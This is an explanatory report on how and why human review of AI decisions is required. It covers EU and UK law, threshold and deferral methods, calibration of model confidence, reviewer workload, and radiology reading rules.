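# Human review of AI decisions in healthcare, finance, content moderation and autonomous systems: where it is required and why

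## What human review means and which general laws require it

Human review of an AI decision means that a person examines an AI system's output in a particular case and has the power to change the result. Hospitals, insurers, banks, online platforms and operators of driverless cars all use it. The law requires it in some of these settings, while in others the organization has decided that its software should not act alone.

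Four ordinary cases illustrate the range of human review. Breast-screening software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, and a radiologist looks at the image and decides whether to call the woman back for tests. A bank's monitoring software lets thousands of payments through but holds a large transfer to a new payee for an analyst to examine. A social media platform's classifier, a program that sorts posts into permitted and forbidden, deletes a photograph, and a moderator restores it after the user appeals. A driverless taxi stops behind a parked delivery van and sends a query to a remote worker, who looks through the car's cameras and suggests a path around the van.

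The most useful way to distinguish these arrangements is by what happens if the person does nothing. The radiologist carries out *review before action*, in which the output has no effect until a person approves it, so an unread mammogram leads to no recall. The moderator carries out *review on request*, in which the deletion takes effect at once and a human looks at it only if the owner appeals. The bank relies on *review of exceptions*, in which the system handles most cases alone and sends some, such as those it is uncertain about, to a person. Nobody checks the payments that the software passes, even if they are fraudulent. The taxi's question is also a review of exceptions, since the car drives itself for the rest of the trip. In *supervision*, a person watches a running system and can intervene, but does not approve each decision. For example, a safety driver supervises a prototype car,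 which keeps going even if the driver is looking at a phone.

The phrase "human in the loop" covers all of these, so it is nearly useless for working out whether a given safeguard would have caught a given mistake. Many organisations combine them. For example, a bank may freeze an account automatically, have an analyst review the freeze the next morning and hear the customer's complaint the week after.

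Lawmakers give several reasons for insisting on a person:

- Catching errors. The EU's AI Act states the aim of human oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
- Keeping someone responsible. An organisation that has to assign the check to a person with real authority will find it harder to say afterwards that nobody decided.
- Treating people fairly. The European Commission's *AI Act* page points out that nobody can reliably find out why an AI system reached a given decision, so a rejected job or benefits applicant may struggle to show unfair treatment. A person can at least hear the objection and give reasons.
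- Reserving some acts for licensed or authorised persons. Prescribing is one. Another is in the AI Act itself: police who want to search recorded footage for a suspect with face recognition must in most cases get authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review.

These reasons for human review can conflict. If catching errors were all that mattered, a reviewer who made the results worse should be removed, but a rule that exists to keep someone responsible, or to reserve an act for license holders, would still require the reviewer.

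### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring, sorting CVs and marking exams. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and product law already requires an outside body to assess that product. Software for robot-assisted surgery is an example.

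The AI Act places duties on two parties, the provider and the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current wording on both. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. When a hospital buys a triage tool, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

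Article 14 begins with design. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
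2. stay aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly, with whatever tools are available for that;
4. decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation or halt it, with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Experiments have measured it in radiologists, among others. Article 14 defines it slightly differently, as automatically relying or over-relying on a system's output, and singles out systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, where the person is supposed to be the safeguard. But it requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency. It does not limit how often they may wrongly agree with the machine or require anyone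 to test them. A provider could plausibly point to a warning in the manual and some training material to show compliance, but experiments would be needed to find out whether either makes a tired reviewer check more carefully.

Of the items on the list, the power to override comes closest to human review in the strict sense, because without it even a person who understands the system perfectly cannot change its decisions.

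The provider must build oversight measures into the product where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Built-in measures could include a display showing which part of an X-ray drove the score or a control for rejecting the score, while the deployer could have another member of staff do a second reading. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a law firm's copy of the lawmakers' explanation, adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override and should respond to its human operator.

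For nearly all high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to supervise and override them, but not that a person approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, meaning systems that recognise people at a distance, typically by their faces. The deployer of such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

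The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's own duties. The deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The list does not mention time, although support arguably includes it. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. If it uses a system on the Annex III list to make or assist decisions about people, it must inform those people that it is doing so. The Act otherwise leaves deployers free to organise the work as they like. Banks and other regulated financial firms are treated as fulfilling the monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance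 rules of financial law.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a human overseer be able to stop a high-risk AI system, and Article 26 requires that the overseer be competent. Neither article limits how many cases one person may handle in an hour.

The Act covers healthcare, finance, content moderation and autonomous systems unevenly. It covers much medical AI through product law and credit scoring through Annex III, which expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Annex III does not list content moderation; the appeal rule for online platforms comes from the Digital Services Act. The Act exempts road vehicles from most of its requirements, including Article 14, and leaves those matters to vehicle legislation. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

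None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Its preamble attributes the delay to the late preparation of technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* lists the same dates for the oversight article specifically. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the missing standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

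The law firm Cooley lists a further date, 2 August 2030, for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. It also describes an exemption, which may matter more in practice, for providers that lawfully put a model of a system on the market before the relevant date. They can keep selling that model without meeting the new obligations until they significantly change its design. A lender or hospital could therefore be using a system in 2029 that was not designed to meet Article 14.

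### Whether a human reviewer takes a system out of the high-risk class

The European Commission put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) out for consultation on 19 May 2026. According to the legal blog post *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026), the draft treats the presence of a human as irrelevant to whether a system counts as high-risk. This is because classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and a person at the end of the process does not change that purpose. For example, a program that scores loan applicants would still be classified as credit scoring if a person made the final decision. The point matters because companies have an obvious motive to argue that a tool which only advises a human should escape the high-risk rules.

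A company therefore gains nothing by adding a person who cannot overturn the output or, on the draft's wording, even one who can. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, reads the draft the same way, reasoning that a high-risk system must have oversight to comply, so oversight cannot also exempt it.

Article 6(3) provides an exemption that depends on the system's purpose. A provider can claim it for a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already finished, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption also covers a system that detects departures from earlier decision patterns, provided that it is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. Providers cannot claim the exemption for a system that profiles people. The Commission wanted to let providers who rely on the exemption skip registering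 their systems in the EU database, but Cooley reports that Parliament and the Council refused.

The guidelines still appear to be a draft. Woollacott's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* says the consultation was open until 23 June 2026, and the Commission's page offers only the May text. In late November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission was still consulting on a related template, which certain deployers will have to use to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights. Feedback on the template is open until 15 January 2027. Even the final guidelines would not be binding. The general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), says that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

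### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

The AI Act's oversight duties do not apply until 2027, but data protection law already gives rights to people affected by automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A visa refusal has a legal effect. The GDPR's example of a similarly significant effect is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

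Although Article 22 is worded as a right, European data protection authorities and the Court of Justice read it as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

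The prohibition on solely automated decisions does not apply if a person is meaningfully involved before the decision takes effect. Without that involvement, an exception may still allow the decision, but the organisation must then provide human review if the individual requests it.

Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's classification under the AI Act, but it takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 therefore gives every organisation a reason to add a reviewer as cheaply as it can. Most of the legal argument about token reviewers comes from this incentive, as does the argument about which step in a process counts as the decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

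In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to state when solely automated decisions are allowed, rather than framing the rule as a right not to be subject to them. The new text would also settle a long dispute over the contract exception by letting an organisation rely on it even where a human could have taken the same decision. The proposal is in a separate bill from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has a similar name and was published on the same day. The Digital Omnibus on AI passed in July 2026 and amends the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery. The amended AI Act leaves the GDPR unchanged, apart from provisions on using personal data to detect bias and to test systems under a regulator's supervision. The existing wording of Article 22 remains the law until Parliament and the Council both adopt the bill that would change it.

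### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines the terms, Article 22B sets the restrictions and Article 22C sets the safeguards. Article 22D lets the government make further rules, including on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

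UK rules cover much the same decisions as EU rules, namely significant ones made without meaningful human involvement. The EU prohibits these decisions by default, whereas a British organisation may make them unless a restriction applies. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (automated decision-making), published in 2026 by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes two restrictions. First, if a decision relies even partly on special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity, the organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that makes the decision necessary. Second, the organisation cannot use "recognised legitimate interest", a list of pre-approved purposes, as its legal basis.

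In the EU, for example, an online lender whose software refuses applicants with no human involved must fit within one of the three exceptions. In the UK, it can rely on its ordinary legitimate interests if it uses no special category data and provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In effect, the UK's normal protection has moved from review before action towards review on request. That places more of the burden on the person who has lost out, who has to notice the decision, understand it and complain.

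A great deal then hangs on the word "meaningful", and the ICO's draft gives a test. The person involved should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

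The reviewer must meet these criteria for every decision about a person, before the organisation applies it. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some people's cases unreviewed. Designing the system does not count as review because it happens before any particular case exists. Entering the data does not count either. The ICO also recommends keeping a record of how the human took part, and warns that profiling, which means evaluating people from their data, can be hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge.

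Of the arrangements described at the start, review before action meets the test if the reviewer actually assesses the case. Review of exceptions meets it only for the cases that reach a person; the rest remain solely automated. Supervising the whole system without looking at individual files does not meet it, and neither does review on request. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets a customer's credit limit in real time, and a human examines the case only if the customer challenges it. The ICO treats this as no meaningful involvement. The challenge is a safeguard that follows an automated decision and cannot turn it into a human one.

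The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated hiring, gives a clear example of a reviewer who fails. An employer's tool marks each job candidate red, amber or green. The recruiting manager can see every score and open every candidate's answers, and was trained to review them all. In practice, the manager concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them.

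This manager meets most of the test's requirements. The manager has access to the answers, the authority to advance a red candidate and the relevant training, and acts before any rejection goes out. But the manager doesn't really assess the red candidates or the answers behind their scores. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped those rejections and that they are solely automated decisions, even though a human clicked the button. The green candidates may well have had a human decision, because the same manager reads and weighs up their answers.

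Most of the employers the ICO spoke to believed that their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to open the files of candidates with low scores. It also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals said that they automated rejections entirely.

An employer in this position has two lawful choices. It can make sure that someone properly considers every candidate, including those rated red, because a glance does not count as review. Or it can accept that the software is rejecting people and give those people the Article 22C safeguards, so that a red candidate can learn how the decision was made and get a person to look again.

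This is the regulator's reading of the statute and not yet settled guidance. The draft dates from 31 March 2026, and Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* gives 29 May as the end of the consultation. On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). Its online advertising report of 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), still lists guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The final text will also feed into a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In the meantime, the duties in Articles 22A to 22C bind organisations.

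## How cases are selected for human review

When people review only exceptions, the system has to select which cases they see. It does this in much the same way for mammograms, payments and social media posts. A model gives an output, such as "legitimate payment", and a score for how likely that output is to be right. The system acts on outputs that score above a confidence threshold and queues the rest for a person to review.

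For example, a bank with a threshold of 95% lets through a payment that its software rates 99% likely to be legitimate, and holds one rated 80% likely for an analyst to review. A higher threshold usually lets fewer mistakes through but gives analysts more to do, sometimes much more. The medical image model in *MedJev* (2026) was right on 62% of its test cases overall, and on 93% of the cases in which its confidence was highest. Those cases made up 14% of the total, so a hospital that wanted the higher accuracy would have to send the other 86% to a clinician.

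A low score is only one possible trigger. Others include:

- Random samples. Reviewers check a fixed share of all cases, whatever the score. This is slow: if the system is wrong in 1% of the cases it handles alone, a reviewer has to read about 100 of them to find one mistake. But it shows how often the system is wrong when it is confident.
- High stakes. A bank might send every transfer above a certain amount to an analyst. This limits the largest losses, but analysts spend much of their time on transfers that the software had right.
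- Unusual inputs. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, separate ambiguous cases, which lie close to the boundary between two answers, from novel ones, which resemble little or nothing in the training data. A confidence score can miss novel cases because models are sometimes confident about things they have never seen, so some systems also measure how far each case lies from the training data.
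- Legal category. A law may require a clinician to decide every denial of care, for instance. The score is irrelevant here, and the organisation cannot shorten the queue by moving a threshold.

### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs and on how good the reviewers are. Let *q* be the probability that the machine is wrong about a case, *L* the cost of an error, *e* the reviewer's error rate and *c* the cost of a review. If the system acts alone, the expected cost is *qL*. If it asks a person, the organisation pays for the review and still bears the cost of the reviewer's own mistakes, which comes to *c* + *eL*. Review therefore pays when

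*qL* > *c* + *eL*, that is, when *q* > *e* + *c*/*L*.

Suppose an error costs €500, the reviewer's time costs €5 per case and reviewers are wrong 4% of the time. The threshold is 0.04 + 5/500, or 5%, so the system should send a case to a reviewer when its confidence is below 95%. Reviewers' errors add an average of €20 per case, which brings the cost of a review to €25. If the system has a 3% chance of being wrong, a decision without review costs an average of €15, so a review would waste €10. If the chance is 10%, a decision without review costs an average of €50, so a review would save €25.

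Raising the stakes lowers the threshold only slightly. If an error cost €50,000 instead of €500, the threshold would fall from 5% to 4.01%, and it could never fall below the reviewer's own error rate of 4%. Sending a case to a person who is more likely than the machine to get it wrong makes the expected result worse, however important the case is. There may still be other good reasons to do it, such as keeping someone responsible.

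The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out in papers of 1957 and 1970 when a pattern recognition system should refuse to answer. The later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), relates the rate of refusals to the rate of errors and gives the best rule for refusing, which is to refuse when the probability of the most likely answer is below a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a refusal is a fifth as bad as an error. The system should then answer "yes" if the probability of yes is above 80%, "no" if it is below 20%, and refuse in between. The formula above reduces to Chow's rule if the reviewer never errs.

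In most real decisions, one kind of error is worse than the other. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough on a given day to harm salmon. They weighted a false negative, a warm day that the software misses, 100 times as heavily as a review, and a false positive three times as heavily. If the reviewer is always right, a day that the software calls safe should then go to review when the chance of error is above 1%, and a day that it calls dangerous when the chance is above 33%. A single threshold for both would either miss too many warm days or waste time on false alarms.

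Yu and colleagues also simulated imperfect reviewers. Because missed warm days were such serious errors, their system sent people many days for review, and the software was already right on about 93% of them. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. An organisation that does not know its reviewers' error rate therefore cannot tell whether review is helping.

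### Learning to defer

The formula uses one error rate for the reviewer, but people are better at some cases than others. *Learning to defer* trains a system on past cases that include both human decisions and the correct answers, so that it learns where the human does better. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced an early version. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) developed a way to train a single model that either makes a prediction or hands the case to the expert, and that adapts to the particular expert.

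*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that, if review costs nothing, the ideal rule is to defer a case whenever a person is more likely than the model to get it right. For example, if a model is 80% sure about a blurred X-ray and radiologists get only 70% of such images right, the model should keep the case. If it is 90% sure about another X-ray but radiologists get 98% of that kind right, it should hand the case over. A fixed confidence threshold of 85% would do the opposite in both cases.

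The method also has weaknesses. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) points out that handing over the whole case can waste information. In its artificial example, the machine has one feature of each case and the human has another, and the answer depends on both, so choosing between them helps little. Reviewers' performance also changes as they tire during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) found that a system that tracked the reviewer's recent record did better than standard methods on chest X-rays and hate speech.

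The way cases are selected can also affect how accurately reviewers judge them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) set three deferral methods to hand over about 10% of a collection of chest X-rays. The methods handed over between 38% and 48% of the images in the rarer class, so reviewers would see a higher proportion of that class than the full collection contains. In a separate experiment, 226 people sorted pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Those who saw 90% smooth galaxies classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, against 72% for people who saw an even mix, possibly because a long run of the same answer made them doubt their judgement. The participants were not experts and got no feedback, so the size of the effect may be different for radiologists. Even so, a reviewer's error rate measured on ordinary cases may be wrong for the cases selected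 for review.

### Scores that do not match accuracy

A threshold works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that the model is right about 90% of the time when it gives a score of 90%, about 60% of the time when it gives 60%, and so on. Suppose the bank's model reports 97% confidence, so the system acts without review. If the model is wrong in 12% of such cases, errors cost an average of €60 per decision, whereas a review would have cost €25.

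Researchers often measure calibration using the expected calibration error. They sort cases into bands by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses on four-option questions and reports 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875.

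Language models can output their confidence in words or numbers, and recent tests have found that the reliability of these estimates varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer. Five models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of Google's newer models.

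Calibration tends to be worse on very hard questions. *Humanity's Last Exam*, from Scale Labs, is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. When it first appeared, models answered fewer than 10% correctly, with calibration errors above 80 percentage points. The most accurate model on the current leaderboard answers 54.8% correctly, with a calibration error of 39 points. The runner-up answers 46.5% correctly, but its calibration error is 20 points, so an organisation choosing a model for a system with human review might reasonably prefer it.

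A badly calibrated score can still put cases in a useful order. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometry and estimate its chance of solving each one. Across 87 valid problems, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). About 71% of the time, a problem it solved had a higher estimate than one it failed to solve. Those scores would be useless in the formula above, but they could help a reviewer decide what to look at first.

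Sometimes even ranking cases by confidence is uninformative. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested whether six models could match three short texts to the writers' ages. For five of the models, higher confidence did not go with better answers. Three did no better than chance or close to it, yet reported average confidence of 73% to 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time but reported 67%. The test used only three texts, so it is evidence that such failures occur but gives little indication of how common they are.

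Training can make calibration better or worse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can worsen calibration, according to evidence cited in *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should train models for self-consistency. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a training method that improved calibration on 16 benchmarks. An organisation should therefore recheck its threshold whenever the supplier updates the model.

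Organisations can also replace the model's stated confidence with a score based on their own reviewers' decisions. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to read the treatment histories of 136 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and decide whether each change of drugs began a new line of treatment. The model rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 for 96% of these decisions, so the ratings gave clinicians little help in choosing which ones to check. Oni and colleagues instead based their score on how often clinicians had overturned similar decisions.

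They then simulated how many patients clinicians would have to review before no more than 5% of the whole group still had an uncorrected error:

| How the system chose patients for review | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| By the model's stated confidence | 62.2% |
| By clinicians' past decisions | 44.6% |
| With perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

In practice, clinicians cannot see the remaining errors directly, so they would have to rely on an estimate to decide when to stop reviewing. The estimate from the new score typically reached 5% after they had reviewed 56% of patients, when the true figure was 2.1%. The estimate from the model's stated confidence reached 5% only after they had reviewed 84%.

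### Confident errors that nobody sees

Even a well-calibrated system makes some errors with high confidence. If it decides 9,400 cases a day without human review and gets 1% of them wrong, 94 errors a day go unseen. Under the formula, these cases are not reviewed because finding the errors would cost more than the errors do. That is reasonable only if the organisation's estimates of the error rate and the cost are roughly right, which it cannot check by looking at the cases in the review queue.

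*Pinocchio* (2026) tested this kind of routing on 1,006 medical and scientific benchmark questions, for a hypothetical telehealth service that sends confident answers straight to patients. The language model got 454 questions wrong, and 26 of those wrong answers had scores above 0.8, which put them in the high-confidence group. In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a system for questions about medical images flagged 10.6% of cases. More than nine in ten of the flagged cases were real errors, but they made up only 49.8% of all errors. A reviewer who saw only the flagged cases would have no sign that the system was missing about half the errors.

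Random samples are the usual way to find errors in cases the AI does not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to their target error rate, even assuming the AI found every error of the types it could detect. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number to 27, because the AI could not detect some types of error. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, recommend a separate layer of oversight to find such errors, in which people study the system's results over many cases and retrain or redesign it if necessary.

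### Reviewers who make the same mistakes as the machine

The worked example assumed that reviewers are wrong 4% of the time, whether or not the machine is wrong. In practice, the cases the machine gets wrong may also be hard for reviewers, or the machine's answer may sway them. Pesenti and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing people the model's prediction moved their judgements towards it.

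Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of the machine's errors and never changes a correct answer. When the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, this reviewer is wrong in 4%, as in the example. But when the machine is wrong in 10% of cases, the reviewer is wrong in 8%. Review then costs €45, against €50 for letting the machine act alone, so it saves €5 instead of the expected €25. A test on easy cases would not reveal this problem, so the organisation needs to measure how often reviewers correct the machine when it is wrong.

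Using a second language model as the reviewer has the same weakness. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* cites research showing that different language models often give the same wrong answer. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between two independent people.

### When the queue is longer than the day

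A threshold that makes sense for each case can still send reviewers more cases than they can handle. A system that flags 6% of 10,000 daily cases sends 600 to reviewers. If each reviewer can handle 100 cases a day, that takes six reviewers.

Suppose the flagged share doubles to 12% for one day, perhaps because of a new scam or a breaking news story. The six reviewers finish 600 of the 1,200 cases. The next day the share returns to 6%, but the 600 new cases take all of the team's time, so the backlog stays at 600. Every later case waits an extra day until someone adds capacity. With seven reviewers, the backlog would be 500 after the first day, and the team would clear it at 100 cases a day over the next five days.

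A review team therefore needs more people than an average day requires. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that a queue stays stable only if the average demand for human attention, including rework, is below capacity. If one reviewed case in 20 comes back for a second look, six reviewers face about 630 cases a day and keep falling further behind.

To clear 1,200 cases in a day, the same reviewers would have to spend half as long on each one. If that doubled their error rate to 8%, the threshold in the worked example would rise from 5% to 9%, and some cases in the queue would no longer be worth reviewing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes plotting reviewers' errors against their daily workload and capping the workload below the point where errors begin to rise. It also recommends planting known errors in the queue to check that reviewers still catch them.

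That leaves three things the system can do with a case that nobody has time to review:

1. It can wait. This suits a payment that is not urgent, but not a scan of a patient who may be bleeding.
2. It can act anyway. If the machine is wrong in 10% of the 600 leftover cases, this produces 60 errors, against 24 if people had reviewed them. It may also turn a decision that the organisation describes as human into a solely automated one, with the legal consequences that follow.
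3. It can fall back to a safe default, ideally one that is easy to undo, such as holding a payment. The default is not always harmless: a driverless taxi that stops to wait for an answer may block the road, and a held payment may be someone's rent.

The organisation can also raise the threshold for the day and rank cases by *qL* − (*c* + *eL*), the expected saving from review, so that reviewers work where they save the most. If fraud would lose the whole payment, reviewing a €50 payment with a 30% chance of fraud saves about €8, while reviewing a €20,000 payment with an 8% chance saves about €795, so the larger payment ranks higher despite its lower risk of fraud. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes a similar argument, and adds that priority should depend on whether the reviewer can do anything about the error. The organisation cannot use this approach to skip cases that the law requires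 a person to decide.

A sudden rise in flagged cases can also mean that conditions have changed and the scores are no longer reliable. Yu and colleagues moved their salmon software to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. Their check for unusual inputs flagged every day at every station. If reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time, the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations would be to send them every case. Reviewing every case in the system with 10,000 cases a day would take 100 reviewers instead of six. Yu and colleagues conclude that a system in this state needs to be recalibrated on local data before anyone continues using it.

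## Medical images: when a radiologist must read them

Under the threshold rule, a hospital would let software report the scans it classifies with the highest confidence and send radiologists the rest. For many kinds of scan, American and British law forbids this, so a person reads every image, including those the software rates as almost certainly normal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already cleared more than 1,000 AI algorithms, over 75% of them for radiology, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026).

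### What the software does to a scan

A screening mammogram usually consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast. A technologist takes them, and they join a worklist, the queue of examinations waiting for a radiologist. The radiologist opens the images, looks for suspicious areas, judges how likely each one is to be cancer and signs a report. Software can help with any of these steps or do the whole job, and the effect of a missed cancer depends on which:

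| Type of software | What it does | Who reads the images | If it misses a cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Moves suspicious examinations up the worklist | A radiologist reads them all | The woman waits longer for her result |
| Detection | Marks suspicious areas | A radiologist reads them all | The radiologist has to find it unaided |
| Diagnosis | Scores how likely a finding is to be cancer | A radiologist reads them all | A low score may persuade the radiologist to dismiss it |
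| Autonomous reporting | Issues the report | Nobody, for the examinations it reports | The woman gets a normal result |

The FDA treats triage, detection and diagnosis as separate types of device. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, also lists a combined type that marks findings and scores them.

Triage matters most in emergencies. Software that moves a scan with a suspected brain haemorrhage from twentieth place in the queue to first may save a life. If the software misses the haemorrhage, the scan stays in twentieth place or falls further back as the software moves other scans ahead of it.

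With the first three types, a radiologist still reviews the images before anyone acts on them, but the software can influence the result. In experiments, wrong marks and scores misled even experienced readers.

### Where the reading requirement comes from

In the United States, the requirement comes partly from how the FDA clears software. Most radiology software goes through 510(k), or premarket notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA then clears it for a stated use, which normally includes a doctor. For example, MammoScreen 4, which marks and scores findings on mammograms, is cleared to help interpreting physicians, with a warning against basing decisions about a patient's care solely on its output, according to a copy of the clearance published by the consultancy Innolitics. The FDA's class for detection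 software likewise covers programs that work with radiologists and do not replace them, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*.

An FDA clearance limits the uses for which the manufacturer can market the product. It does not directly determine who must read an image in a hospital, because the FDA does not regulate how doctors practise medicine.

For mammograms, a federal quality rule does. The text in eCFR's *Quality standards*, from the online edition of the federal code, requires anyone who interprets mammograms independently to be a licensed physician. Before starting, the physician needs:

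- certification in a suitable specialty, or at least three months of formal training in reading mammograms;
- 60 hours of medical education in mammography;
- at least 240 examinations read under supervision, normally within the previous six months.

After that, the physician must read at least 960 examinations every 24 months and continue training. Anyone who falls behind must read under supervision again before resuming independent work.

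The same rule requires every mammography report to name the physician who interpreted the images. These provisions do not mention AI, but software cannot hold a medical licence, so a report based on images that no physician interpreted would break the rule. The rule does not require a second physician to read the images. It sets a minimum number of examinations that a physician must read but no maximum, so, like the EU's AI Act, it does not guarantee the physician enough time.

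This rule covers only mammography. In an American hospital, whether a radiologist must read a chest X-ray or a head scan depends mainly on the software's cleared use and on state laws about who may practise medicine.

The UK's rule covers more kinds of image because it comes from radiation safety law. The Care Quality Commission enforces the regulations in England. According to its official guidance, *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, only qualified and trained human operators can be responsible for the clinical evaluation of an exposure, which includes interpreting the image. AI may support the human decision but cannot legally replace it. The operator does not have to be a radiologist, and in Britain specially trained radiographers report many X-rays.

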